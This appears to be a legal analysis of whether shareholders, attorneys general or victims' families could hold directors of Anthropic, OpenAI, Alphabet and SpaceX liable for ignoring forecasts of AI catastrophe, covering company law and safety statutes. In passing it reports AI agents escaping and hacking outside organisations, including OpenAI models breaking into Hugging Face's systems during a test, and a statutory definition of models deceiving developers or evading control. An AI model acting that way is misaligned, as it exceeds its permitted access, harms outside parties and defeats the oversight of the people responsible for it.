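A study of about a million resolved questions on four platforms found that forecasts broadly matched what happened, with systematic bias in some high-stakes areas, according to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026). Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but that nobody yet knows how well this skill carries over to unusual ones, such as what would happen if some condition held. That uncertainty applies especially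 to questions about catastrophe, which are highly unusual.

Careless reporting also introduces errors. The Forecasting Research Institute once asked panellists to predict how the panel would later judge the pace of AI progress, then presented their answers as if they were the experts' own probabilities. It corrected the report after outside critics objected, as the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP* shows. Trans Union's directors made a similar mistake about their price range.

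### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against relying on these forecasts. They consider three ways to justify a probability. An insurer can count similar past events, but AI has never caused an extinction. An astronomer can use physics to calculate an asteroid's path, but no comparable theory covers AI. The third way is personal judgement, and they see no reason for a government to restrict people's freedom because of other people's judgement, even when it is expressed as a number.

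They also deny that a good record on everyday questions helps. Forecasters often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true probability is p and the forecaster says f, the mistake adds on average

(f − p)²

to the score, and lower scores are better. Suppose a danger has a true probability of 0.01 percent and a forecaster says 1 percent. The hundredfold exaggeration costs about 0.0001. Saying 55 percent when the truth is 50 costs 0.0025, or 25 times as much. Someone can therefore exaggerate every rare disaster and still look like an excellent forecaster. The arithmetic is right, though it protects people who understate rare disasters just as well.

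Ezra Karger, the Forecasting Research Institute's research director, answers that policy debates already contain unstated probabilities. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, he says that both experts and superforecasters may be wrong, but that published numbers let people see where they disagree and why. Narayanan seems to see some value in published forecasts too, since he co-wrote the paper that launched LEAP, whose questions are mostly about events that people can check within a few years.

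The argument also changes when it is applied to a board instead of a government. Narayanan and Kapoor worry about a state that imposes burdens on citizens who reasonably reject its estimate. The Tokyo High Court had a similar concern when it asked for evidence that would persuade people who cared about the cost of closing the plant. But directors who delay a release mainly restrict their own company, while directors who go ahead impose a risk on outsiders who never accepted the company's low estimate. Either way, the board relies on some probability, even if it never writes it down.

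Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to inexpensive precautions. They favour policies that would help across a wide range of risk estimates, including a very low one. Even the LEAP median of 0.3 percent by 2030 implies about 2.4 million expected deaths, since 10 percent of the world's population is more than 800 million people. A measure that removed a thousandth of that risk would save some 2,400 lives on average. The dispute over whether the true figure is 0.3 or 20 percent therefore matters most for drastic steps such as a long halt, and much less for monitoring a test environment.

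The seismologists in the TEPCO case had three earthquakes in 400 years to work from, and their own headquarters gave the resulting probability a C. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no past cases and would deserve a lower grade. A company's internal estimate could deserve a better one if it drew on tests of a particular model and on the frequency of incidents like those of May and July, because staff can count them.

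### Which forecasts would count most

The table grades each kind of warning as evidence against a board, on the assumption that the directors saw it.

| Kind of forecast | What it concerns | Probability | Time horizon | Names a precaution? | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panels (Saeri and colleagues, LEAP) | AI worldwide | 0.3 to 21.5 percent, depending on the definition | 2030 | No, or only in general terms | Weak |
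| Forecasts by AI models | AI worldwide | 0.47 percent | 2030 | No | Weak |
| Executives' estimates | Civilisation as a whole | 10 to 25 percent (Amodei) | Usually none | Rarely | Weak on the danger, fair on what the director believed |
| Employees' public estimates | Future superintelligence | Above 10 percent (Hubinger) | Ten years | Sometimes, as an industry slowdown | Fair |
| Anthropic's prospectus | The company and its industry | None | None | No | Weak on the danger, strong on knowledge |
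| System cards | One model | A threshold, crossed or not | The release decision | Yes | Fair to strong |
| Reports on incidents | One failure and its causes | None needed, since it happened | A repeat at any time | Yes, with a list of fixes | Strong |

Executives' estimates are hard to place in this ranking. Amodei's range is too vague to prove how dangerous any model is, but bad faith depends on what a director believed, and he has stated his beliefs publicly. That doesn't mean he acted disloyally, because a person can think AI very dangerous and sincerely believe that the world is safer if careful companies build it, as Anthropic's leaders say they do. The estimate counts against him only if the records show that he ignored a precaution he thought necessary.

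The incident reports are the strongest basis for a claim against directors, although they contain no probabilities. They describe a particular failure at a particular company, with a cause that engineers understood and fixes that the company chose itself. Under the door plug ruling, OpenAI's directors would probably be safe if someone was working through the list of fixes, even slowly. If a board let that work lapse and then suffered a second escape, its defense would be much weaker, and shareholders could make their case without an expert on catastrophic AI risk.

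## Who could sue the directors of Anthropic, OpenAI, Alphabet and SpaceX

Shareholders' right to sue directors over a warning that reached the board differs among AI developers. Anthropic and OpenAI are Delaware public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people their companies affect. Alphabet, which owns Google, is an ordinary Delaware corporation. SpaceX is a Texas corporation, and Texas law protects directors even more than Delaware law does.

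| Company | Who chooses the directors | Holding a shareholder needs to sue on the company's behalf |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A trust elects a majority, and the founders control the vote on the rest | $2 million of shares to challenge how the board balanced profit and the public, otherwise any number |
| OpenAI | The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation | For the same challenge, 2 percent of the shares, or $2 million if they are listed |
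| Alphabet | Shareholders, with two founders holding most of the votes | Any number |
| SpaceX | Shareholders, of whom Elon Musk is the largest | Up to 3 percent, depending on the company's charter and bylaws |

### The balance Anthropic's directors must strike

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 after a record offering that raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Its charter commits it to developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, its directors must balance that purpose, the shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct.

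Only shareholders can enforce the statute's balancing requirement. Someone who lost a relative in a disaster caused by an Anthropic model would be materially affected, but could not sue the directors under the statute for getting the balance wrong.

The statute also protects directors against shareholders. Directors satisfy the duty to balance if their decision is informed and disinterested, and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". If directors with no conflict of interest fail in this duty, that does not count as bad faith or disloyalty for the purposes of exculpation and indemnity, unless the charter provides otherwise. So a shareholder who proved only that the directors had neglected the public would normally recover nothing.

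Owning shares does not by itself create a conflict of interest, unless it would do so in an ordinary company. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each of the seven founders holds about 240 million shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price. Two founders, Dario and Daniela Amodei, sit on the board. A plaintiff would have to show that the Amodeis stood to gain from a release in a way that other shareholders did not.

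Shareholders who sue to enforce the balancing requirement must together own at least 2 percent of the company or, if it is listed, shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. Before Anthropic listed, 2 percent at its expected valuation of $1.5 trillion was $30 billion. Since the listing, $2 million has been enough, which is about 24,100 shares at the offer price of $83. The rule would have kept out ClientEarth, which held 27 Shell shares, but not an ordinary pension fund.

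A court first applied these protections in July 2026, when Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook of the Delaware Court of Chancery decided *Drakes Landing Associates v. Tilden Park Capital Management*. The company in that case, MPower Financing, finances international students. According to the law firm Reed Smith, MPower ran short of cash in early 2025. Two existing investors lent it money on terms that could raise their stake from about 25 percent to nearly 85 percent, and other shareholders sued the directors who had negotiated the loan.

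Directors who sell control of an ordinary Delaware company must seek the best price for its shareholders. Cook instead held the directors of a public benefit corporation to the three-way balance, according to *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, 2026). He dismissed the claims because the shareholders had complained mainly about their own financial interests and had not challenged the balance as a whole.

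A shareholder who complained only about safety would likewise have to explain how the directors had misjudged profit, the public and the mission together, much as Trower expected ClientEarth to do in the Shell case. Cook also held that a decision no sensible person would approve amounts to corporate waste, which is very hard to prove. Simmerman and colleagues conclude that an informed and disinterested board has "significant protection and flexibility". Their firm, Wilson Sonsini, advised Anthropic on its listing, but Cook's ruling supports their conclusion.

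The protection covers decisions that involve the balance. A board that never considered safety has made no such decision, and public benefit corporations remain subject to the rest of Delaware company law, including the oversight duty. The directors could still argue that neglecting safety is a failure to balance, which the statute does not treat as bad faith. A shareholder could avoid that argument, and probably the $2 million threshold, by alleging only that the directors knowingly failed to monitor the company's compliance with law. No court has had to decide this. The shareholder's reading seems better, because the statute changes ordinary duties only where it imposes different requirements, and it has no requirements about monitoring.

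On the present facts, such a claim would still be hard to win. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whereas Boeing had no comparable committee before the Lion Air crash. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* names the Anthropic committee's members as Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

Scholars have doubted that the public benefit form makes much difference. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, notes that the business judgment rule already protects most directors of ordinary companies who take outsiders into account. The form helps directors most when caution would cost shareholders a lot of money. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the sale of Twitter as an example. Musk offered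 so much more than Twitter's advisers thought the company was worth that its directors could not have cited distrust of him as a reason to refuse, as directors of a public benefit corporation could have. Similarly, Anthropic's directors can delay a profitable model for the public's sake without much fear of a lawsuit, but the statute gives nearly as much protection to directors who release it too soon.

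At least every two years, such a company must also tell its shareholders what objectives the board has set for the public benefit and how far it has met them. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) lists solving the technical problems of AI safety as the first of five goals. Although the company chooses its own measures of success, a report like this could be more useful to a plaintiff than the duty to balance, because a court can compare a published statement with what the directors knew when they made it.

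### The trust that elects the majority

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has seats for five trustees, who have no financial stake in Anthropic. In 2023 it could elect only one of the company's five directors, with more to follow over time, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). It can now elect and remove a majority of the board through a single Class T share, which carries no right to profits. Lichtenberg reports that four trustee seats were filled at the time of the October filing, one of them by Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman. If the trustees learned that directors they had elected were ignoring a forecast, they could replace those directors without going to court.

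Making the trustees act is much harder. Sharma, who works on international AI standards, writes in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (2026) that outside shareholders can enforce the trust agreement only if they hold at least 10 percent of the relevant voting power, have held it continuously for a year and keep it throughout the lawsuit. The relevant voting power excludes the trustees' shares and the founders' special share. Anthropic has roughly 17 billion shares, so even if only half of them counted, 10 percent would cost about $70 billion at the offer price. An investor who first bought at the listing could not qualify before November 2027.

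The trustees, the company and the founders can each enforce the agreement, but all except the trustees profit when Anthropic does. *Amoral Drift* identified this weakness before the agreement became public. Shareholders might sue trustees who harmed the company, but they have little reason to sue trustees who let it take "unsafe but profitable" risks. In Frazier's *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure* (2026), a podcast from the legal site Lawfare, the Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita discusses what would make a safety commitment last when it conflicts sharply with profit. It would help to give the right to sue to someone who gains nothing from a release, but Anthropic's documents give that right only to the trustees, the people who would need to be sued.

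The founders' Class F share carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, including the election of directors whom the trust does not choose. If most of the founders cannot agree how to vote it, its votes follow those of the public shares. It disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Public shareholders therefore cannot vote out directors over safety, which leaves litigation as almost their only remedy.

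The trust was meant to make the board more independent, but it also makes litigation harder. Directors chosen by disinterested trustees look independent of the Amodeis, so a shareholder who argued that asking the board to sue would be futile would have to show that the directors themselves were likely to be liable.

### When Anthropic's board must approve a risk report

Anthropic's board does not have to approve every release. Under the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities, the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), staff write risk reports. Sharma explains that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the resulting plan can go ahead.

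The board and the trust must both approve the report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the marginal-risk argument that Anthropic's model adds little danger because rivals' models pose the same danger anyway. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the reports as a way for the company to signal that it considers the industry's overall risk unacceptably high, even if it proceeds. Anthropic says that since April 2026 the trust can also request an outside review of a risk report and approve the reviewers.

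This rule determines which claim a shareholder could bring. If executives accept a forecast of mass harm under the ordinary procedure and the board never sees it, a shareholder would do better to sue the chief executive. If the report relies on marginal risk, the directors must read and sign it, so they can't later deny knowledge. But Delaware courts are least willing to review this kind of deliberate decision on a written analysis. The rule therefore makes a lawsuit less likely to succeed, although it makes a well-informed decision more likely.

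Sharma notes that the policy does not settle what happens if management, the board and the trust disagree. He suggests that before the board approves a launch, the finance chief calculate the cost of delaying it by 90 days, so that directors know whether the company could afford to wait. The calculation would also be good evidence for directors who approved the launch, because it would show that they had considered a delay.

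### OpenAI's foundation and the attorneys general

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later raised money through subsidiaries that capped investors' profits. In October 2025 it turned its business into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove all the company's directors. OpenAI agreed on the terms of the change with the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based.

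Those terms include a stricter duty than the one Anthropic's directors have. On safety and security, OpenAI's directors must consider only the company's mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits all of humanity, not shareholders' financial interests. The foundation's safety committee can also require further safeguards or halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair is not on the company's board but may attend the board's meetings.

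OpenAI's safety duty could weaken the protection that the public benefit statute gives its directors, because that protection covers decisions that involve balancing interests, and the directors are not supposed to balance on safety. If the minutes showed that a director voted to release a dangerous model because a rival was about to launch, a shareholder could argue that he had considered something he was forbidden to consider. At Alphabet, the rival's launch would be an ordinary business reason. OpenAI's directors would reply that the business judgment rule still protects an honest view that the release served the mission, and that safety questions are rarely separate from commercial ones. The first reply is strong, but accepting the second would leave the safety duty with almost nothing to govern.

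Finding someone to enforce the duty is harder. OpenAI's foundation could remove the directors or have the company sue them, but when the deal closed almost the same people sat on both boards. The terms gave the foundation a year to have at least two directors who were not on the company's board. Ordinary investors could bring a derivative suit, but while the shares are unlisted they would need to hold at least 2 percent of them, which was worth $10 billion at OpenAI's October 2025 valuation of $500 billion.

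The attorneys general are therefore the most credible enforcers. *Amoral Drift* notes that typically only the state attorney general and a nonprofit's own directors can sue to enforce the directors' duties. An attorney general does not need to own shares or show that asking the board to sue would be futile, and does not profit from releases. But an elected official with a small staff has to choose cases, and would be more likely to demand changes at the company than to sue its directors for damages.

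The dismissal of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, shows how difficult it is to enforce the company's mission. The nonprofit's board dismissed him in November 2023, which it had the legal power to do without going to court. Large numbers of employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor and supplier of computing power, and Altman was back within days. Most of the directors who had dismissed him then left.

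*Amoral Drift* concludes from this that OpenAI and Anthropic guarded against the wrong people. Both companies limited the power of ordinary shareholders but gave large stakes to employees and technology suppliers, whom they needed to keep. The chapter calls these groups "superstakeholders" and predicts that they will push both companies towards profit. The episode is good evidence that employees can defeat a board, but it does not prove that they acted for money, since many may have trusted Altman. The episode also weakens the case for relying on the foundation after a disaster, because its directors would remember what happened last time.

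In the other episode, Musk, an early funder of the nonprofit, sued Altman and OpenAI in 2024, claiming that they had betrayed its mission by commercialising its technology with Microsoft. Fortune (2026) reports that former directors testified that Altman had misled them, and that a federal jury ruled against Musk on 18 May 2026. The verdict did not settle whether anyone could sue over a dangerous release. Musk was an awkward champion of the mission because he owned a rival developer, but he had given money at the start and could afford years of litigation. Few others who care about OpenAI's mission were early funders or could afford such a long case.

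In a suit over a forecast, the directors may matter more as witnesses than as defendants, because a chief executive who had misled the board about safety would be a better target.

*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, by Harvard law professor Jesse Fried and Harvard doctoral candidate Idan Reiter, examines the problem from the investors' side. According to Fortune, they count only three for-profit companies that have given guardians of a mission the power to override investors: the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. An independent board kept authority over Ben & Jerry's social mission after Unilever bought the company in 2000, and the board and Unilever ended up in court. Fried argues that OpenAI's 2025 restructuring does not solve the underlying problem.

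Three companies are too few to prove much, but what happened at OpenAI in 2023 supports both criticisms. Its directors used their power against the investors' wishes, as Fried and Reiter would fear, and then lost it to employees and a supplier, as *Amoral Drift* would predict.

### The suit against Alphabet's board

Alphabet's directors owe their duties to the company and its shareholders, and have no special duty on safety. The company has no mission guardian, but any shareholder can bring a derivative suit. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, Google's founders, control just over half the votes, so other shareholders cannot realistically replace the board.

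In November 2026 shareholders sued Alphabet's directors over AI in a federal court in California. According to Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags*, the shareholders allege that the board ignored signs that the company was misleading the public and unlawfully training its models on creative works, images and voiceprints. They say this led to a "tidal wave of litigation" over copyright and biometric data, which identifies people by features such as their voices and faces.

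These red flags concern conduct that the shareholders say has already happened and broken the law, rather than forecasts of catastrophe, so the complaint fits the oversight duty far better than one based on a safety paper would. Delaware law governs the directors' duties even in a Californian court, and the plaintiffs can support their claim under it by pointing to statutes, as Blue Bell's shareholder could.

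But the copyright claim is weakened by the fact that courts have not settled when training a model on copyrighted work is unlawful. In June 2025 two federal judges in San Francisco accepted that training on books could be fair use, a defence to copyright infringement, though each ruling depended on its facts. A director who sincerely believes the company's lawyers when they say that training is legal is not knowingly breaking the law. The claims over voiceprints may be stronger if a statute clearly requires consent and the board knew the company had not obtained it.

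In 2025 Alphabet settled a derivative suit over antitrust violations by promising to spend $500 million over ten years on its own compliance systems. The directors did not have to repay the company's losses. The shareholders in the AI suit could hope for a similar settlement, which might add a board committee or regular reports on AI. Forecasts might later reach the directors through that committee or those reports, even though the suit is not about forecasts.

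### Texas law and SpaceX

SpaceX moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024, shortly after a Delaware judge struck down Musk's pay package at Tesla. It went public in June 2026, raising $75 billion, according to CBS News. The listing matters because a May 2025 Texas law gives directors of every listed Texas company a strong form of the business judgment rule. Directors of unlisted companies get it only if the company opts in.

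Under this law, a court must presume that directors acted in good faith, on an informed basis, in the company's interests and in obedience to the law. A shareholder must rebut at least one of these presumptions and also prove a breach of duty that involved fraud, intentional misconduct, an act beyond the company's powers or a knowing violation of law. The rule covers failures to act as well as decisions.

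A shareholder in a Delaware company can still win by showing that directors knowingly neglected their duty to monitor, but a shareholder in a Texas company would have to persuade the court that such neglect was intentional misconduct. That argument is reasonable, since deliberately ignoring a known duty is intentional, but Texas courts have decided far fewer oversight cases than Delaware courts and may not accept it.

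Texas also lets a listed company require, in its charter or bylaws, that shareholders hold a minimum stake of up to 3 percent of its shares before they bring a derivative suit. Tesla adopted the full 3 percent within days of the law's passage. At a company worth $1 trillion, that stake would be worth $30 billion. If SpaceX applies the maximum, very few outside investors could sue. Google, which invested in SpaceX in 2015 and competes with it in AI, may be one of them.

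A shareholder who passes the threshold must still send the board a written demand and normally wait 90 days before suing. Delaware excuses the demand if the shareholder shows it would be futile, but Texas has no such exception. If independent directors investigate in good faith and decide that the suit is not in the company's interest, the court must dismiss it. A shareholder's right to inspect records generally excludes emails.

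A threshold measured in billions of dollars selects plaintiffs by wealth, regardless of the merits of their claims, and the largest investors tend to depend on good relations with management. The case for such limits is that derivative suits often benefit lawyers more than companies, as the Caremark suit did. But a court could screen out weak suits by requiring detailed facts, as Delaware does, without shutting out a small shareholder who has strong evidence.

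### One forecast at four companies

Suppose that safety staff at each company tell the board in a report that a new model has a 2 percent chance of causing at least a thousand deaths within a year of release. The directors discuss the report for ten minutes and approve the release, which no statute forbids. Eight months later, criminals use the model to disable hospital systems in several countries, thousands of people die, and the company loses half its value.

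At Alphabet, a pension fund with a few thousand shares could sue. It should be able to get the report and the minutes, because the directors received the report for a vote. It would first argue that ten minutes was too short to make an informed decision about a thousand deaths. A court might well call that gross negligence, as one did when Trans Union's directors spent two hours on a question of price. But the usual exculpation clause would bar damages for carelessness.

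The fund would then have to allege bad faith, and the facts offer little support for that. The directors received the warning, discussed it and made a decision. Criminals caused the disaster, as at SolarWinds, and the company broke no specific law. A court might not treat model safety as mission-critical for a company that earns most of its money from advertising, although a court applied that test to Boeing's directors despite the company's other businesses. The claim would probably fail on the motion to dismiss, because the fund could not show that asking the board to sue would have been futile.

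The fund would have a stronger case if the report recommended a cheap safeguard, such as limiting the model's access to hospital networks, and a director's note showed that the board had cut the discussion short to keep the recommendation out of the minutes. The fund could then argue that the directors knew what they had to do and deliberately avoided it.

Anthropic's shareholders would face the same obstacles, plus the statutory protection for balancing decisions. The ten minutes would matter more here, because that protection requires an informed decision. If a judge found that the directors were not informed, they would lose the protection, but the exculpation clause would still defeat the claim for damages. If the board had relied on the argument that rivals' models were just as dangerous, the trustees would also have approved the report, and would be unlikely to remove directors for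 a decision they had endorsed.

A shareholder with $2 million of Anthropic stock could ask a court to halt the release before the harm occurred, an option that Alphabet's shareholders mostly lack. Anthropic publishes its risk reports, with some redactions, so the shareholder might read the 2 percent estimate in time. An exculpation clause would not prevent such a request. But the directors would only need to show that their decision was rational, and Strine's refusal to stop the sale of Massey Energy suggests that judges hesitate to block a company's plans even when they suspect its leaders of bad faith.

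At OpenAI, the board minutes would matter most. If they showed that a director said during the ten-minute discussion that the release could not wait because the company needed the revenue, the Delaware attorney general could treat that as a breach of the duty to consider only the mission, and ask why the foundation's safety committee had not used its power to halt the release. This is probably the strongest claim at any of the four companies. It would more likely lead to new directors or closer supervision than to damages, and it would fail if the minutes showed that the board had honestly, if hurriedly, judged the safeguards good enough.

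SpaceX's directors would face the least risk from shareholder suits. A plaintiff would need to meet any ownership threshold and wait 90 days, and independent directors could then reject the claim. Even if they did not, ten minutes of discussion is some evidence against fraud or intentional misconduct, and the release broke no law. The case would probably end before a judge considered the report.

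The families of the dead have no claim under company law at any of the four, but they could sue under ordinary tort law, as families have done in the wrongful death suits against OpenAI that Fortune mentions. They would normally sue the company, which has more money than its directors, but in some states they could sue the directors too. In *Frances T. v. Village Green Owners Association* (1986), the California Supreme Court allowed a resident who was attacked in her home to sue the directors of her housing association, after they had made her turn off the outdoor lights she had installed for safety. The court held that directors can be personally liable to outsiders if they authorised the harmful act, or if they knew of a danger under their control and carelessly failed to deal with it.

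The business judgment rule and exculpation clauses do not block such a claim, and the 2 percent report would prove that the directors knew of the danger. The families would still have to show that a prudent director would have refused the release, and that the vote caused the deaths even though criminals carried out the attack. The company would ordinarily indemnify its directors, so the families would gain little by naming them. But if the disaster had bankrupted the company, the directors and their insurers might be the only ones able to pay.

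## Safety statutes and the November 2026 suit against five AI companies

It is becoming harder for a real board to say, as the directors in the four-company example could, that a release broke no law. Since January 2026 California has required the largest AI developers to publish and follow rules for managing catastrophic risk. New York will do the same from January 2027, and the European Union already imposes similar duties. In November 2026 four nonprofits went further than these laws and asked a California court to stop five companies from building more capable models.

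### What a statute changes for a board

Delaware judges treat losses from risky but lawful decisions as business risk, as they did with Citigroup's mortgage losses, but they treat a knowing violation of the statutes and regulations that bind the company as disloyalty.

Suppose a developer's published rules say staff will test every new model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon. The head of safety tells the directors there was no time for the test, and they vote to launch anyway. A few years ago, those rules would have been voluntary, and breaking them would have been a business decision, though perhaps a careless one. If a law requires the company to follow its rules, the directors have knowingly approved breaking the law. An exculpation clause does not cover that, and a shareholder can prove it without showing that anyone's forecast was right.

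Directors who never ask whether the company runs its tests are in much the same position as Blue Bell's board, while those who honestly but wrongly believe that it complies have only made a mistake.

Neither American law sets a maximum level of risk. Directors who receive the 5 percent paper can still lawfully approve the release if the company has assessed the danger, made the required disclosures and applied the safeguards it promised.

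### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

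The law defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
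- evaded the control of its developer or user

The definition contains no percentage, so companies will argue about how small a risk can be and still count as material. A 5 percent estimate from a company's own staff almost certainly counts. An industry-wide forecast is less useful because a court would still have to connect the risk to one developer's models. However, the LEAP panel's high estimate for a disaster that kills at least 50 people makes it hard to call such events unforeseeable.

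A large developer must write, publish and comply with a framework for managing these risks. The framework must explain how the company decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards follow, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects its models from theft, and how it reviews all this before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. It must also describe the internal governance that ensures the company follows through. The company decides what part its board plays. If the framework requires directors to approve certain releases, releasing one of those models without their approval breaks the law.

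With each new model, the company must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from its internal use of models. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

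SB 53 also gives safety staff a route to the board. A large developer must let employees who work on these risks report dangers anonymously. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except anyone whom a report accuses. If an executive withheld the 5 percent paper from the directors, it could still reach them if one of its authors used this channel. The law intends the channel for evidence of a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, or of a violation. A report in those terms would be much closer to a red flag than a yellow box on a quarterly risk chart is.

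The ban on misleading statements may be the most useful provision in a dispute over a forecast. It prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. If staff estimate a 5 percent chance of catastrophe and the published summary describes the danger as negligible, the state can show that the company misdescribed its own assessment without proving that 5 percent was correct. The Tokyo courts spent years on whether the tsunami forecast was credible, a question this kind of claim mostly avoids. Directors who had read both the estimate and the summary and did not correct the summary would have trouble arguing that they knew of no violation.

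Other parts of the law are weak. The company writes the framework, so it can write a vague one that is hard to breach. It can also change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Directors who learned that a launch would breach the framework could therefore amend it first, although the minutes of that meeting would reflect badly on them after a disaster. The attorney general enforces the penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. Lawmakers had cut the maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

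SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident is narrow too. Apart from events that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm, it covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI's models were taking a hacking test when they broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, so the company could plausibly say that SB 53 did not oblige it to report the most serious known escape so far.

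### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has nearly the same thresholds, framework and ban on misleading statements as California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments bring the Act into line with California's law and take effect on 1 January 2027.

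The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, sets a stricter deadline, giving a developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident after it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. The Act also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement with that office, renewing it every two years and paying a share of the office's costs. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Violations include a company's failure to comply with its own framework.

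The Act gives private parties no right to sue over violations, but directors have only a weak argument that this prevents shareholders from relying on it in a derivative suit. Such a suit enforces the directors' duties to their company, and the Act leaves duties and remedies under other law intact. Private plaintiffs cannot sue under the federal food safety statute either, yet the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a derivative suit against Blue Bell's directors to proceed.

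The Act does not count a fall in the value of shares as property damage. A scandal that halved a developer's share price but hurt nobody would therefore not be a catastrophe in New York, although shareholders sue over this kind of loss. Shareholders also could not easily learn about incidents from either state, because New York and California exempt incident reports from public-records requests.

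### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. This threshold is a tenth of the American figure and applies regardless of the company's revenue. The provider of such a model must test it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, secure it against attack and report serious incidents without undue delay.

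These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Neither American law lets a regulator take a model off the market because it is dangerous.

In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice, drafted by independent experts, that gives providers a way to show that they comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it. Meta refused, and Elon Musk's xAI, which SpaceX later absorbed, signed only the safety and security chapter. Companies that do not sign must show in some other way that they comply.

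The code comes closer than the state laws to specifying when a board must stop. Signatories must define in advance which systemic risks they would accept, and go ahead only if the model meets their criteria. A company that set its limit at 1 percent and then received a 5 percent forecast would have to reduce the risk or hold the model back. It could set a looser limit, but it would have to defend that choice to the regulator.

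The code also requires signatories to say who is responsible for systemic risk at each level of the company:

| Responsibility | Who would normally have it |
|---|---|
| Oversight of how the company manages the risk | A board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or a separate independent body |
| Ownership of the risk | The executives who run research or product development |
| Support and monitoring | An executive without those commercial duties, such as a chief risk officer |
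| Assurance that the process works | Internal auditors or outside assessors, who report to the overseeing body |

Anthropic's safety and risk committee and the safety committee of OpenAI's foundation both seem to fit the first row. Once a board assigns safety to a committee, the committee's directors cannot easily say that it was somebody else's job. The assignment also helps them by giving them an independent source of information and a record of having used it.

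Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) cites a Euronews report that the EU's AI Office had sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked outside organisations. Bot Mutiny adds that legal experts dispute whether the AI Act applies to those incidents.

### Who pays under these laws

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
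|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties 2 August 2025, fines 2 August 2026 |
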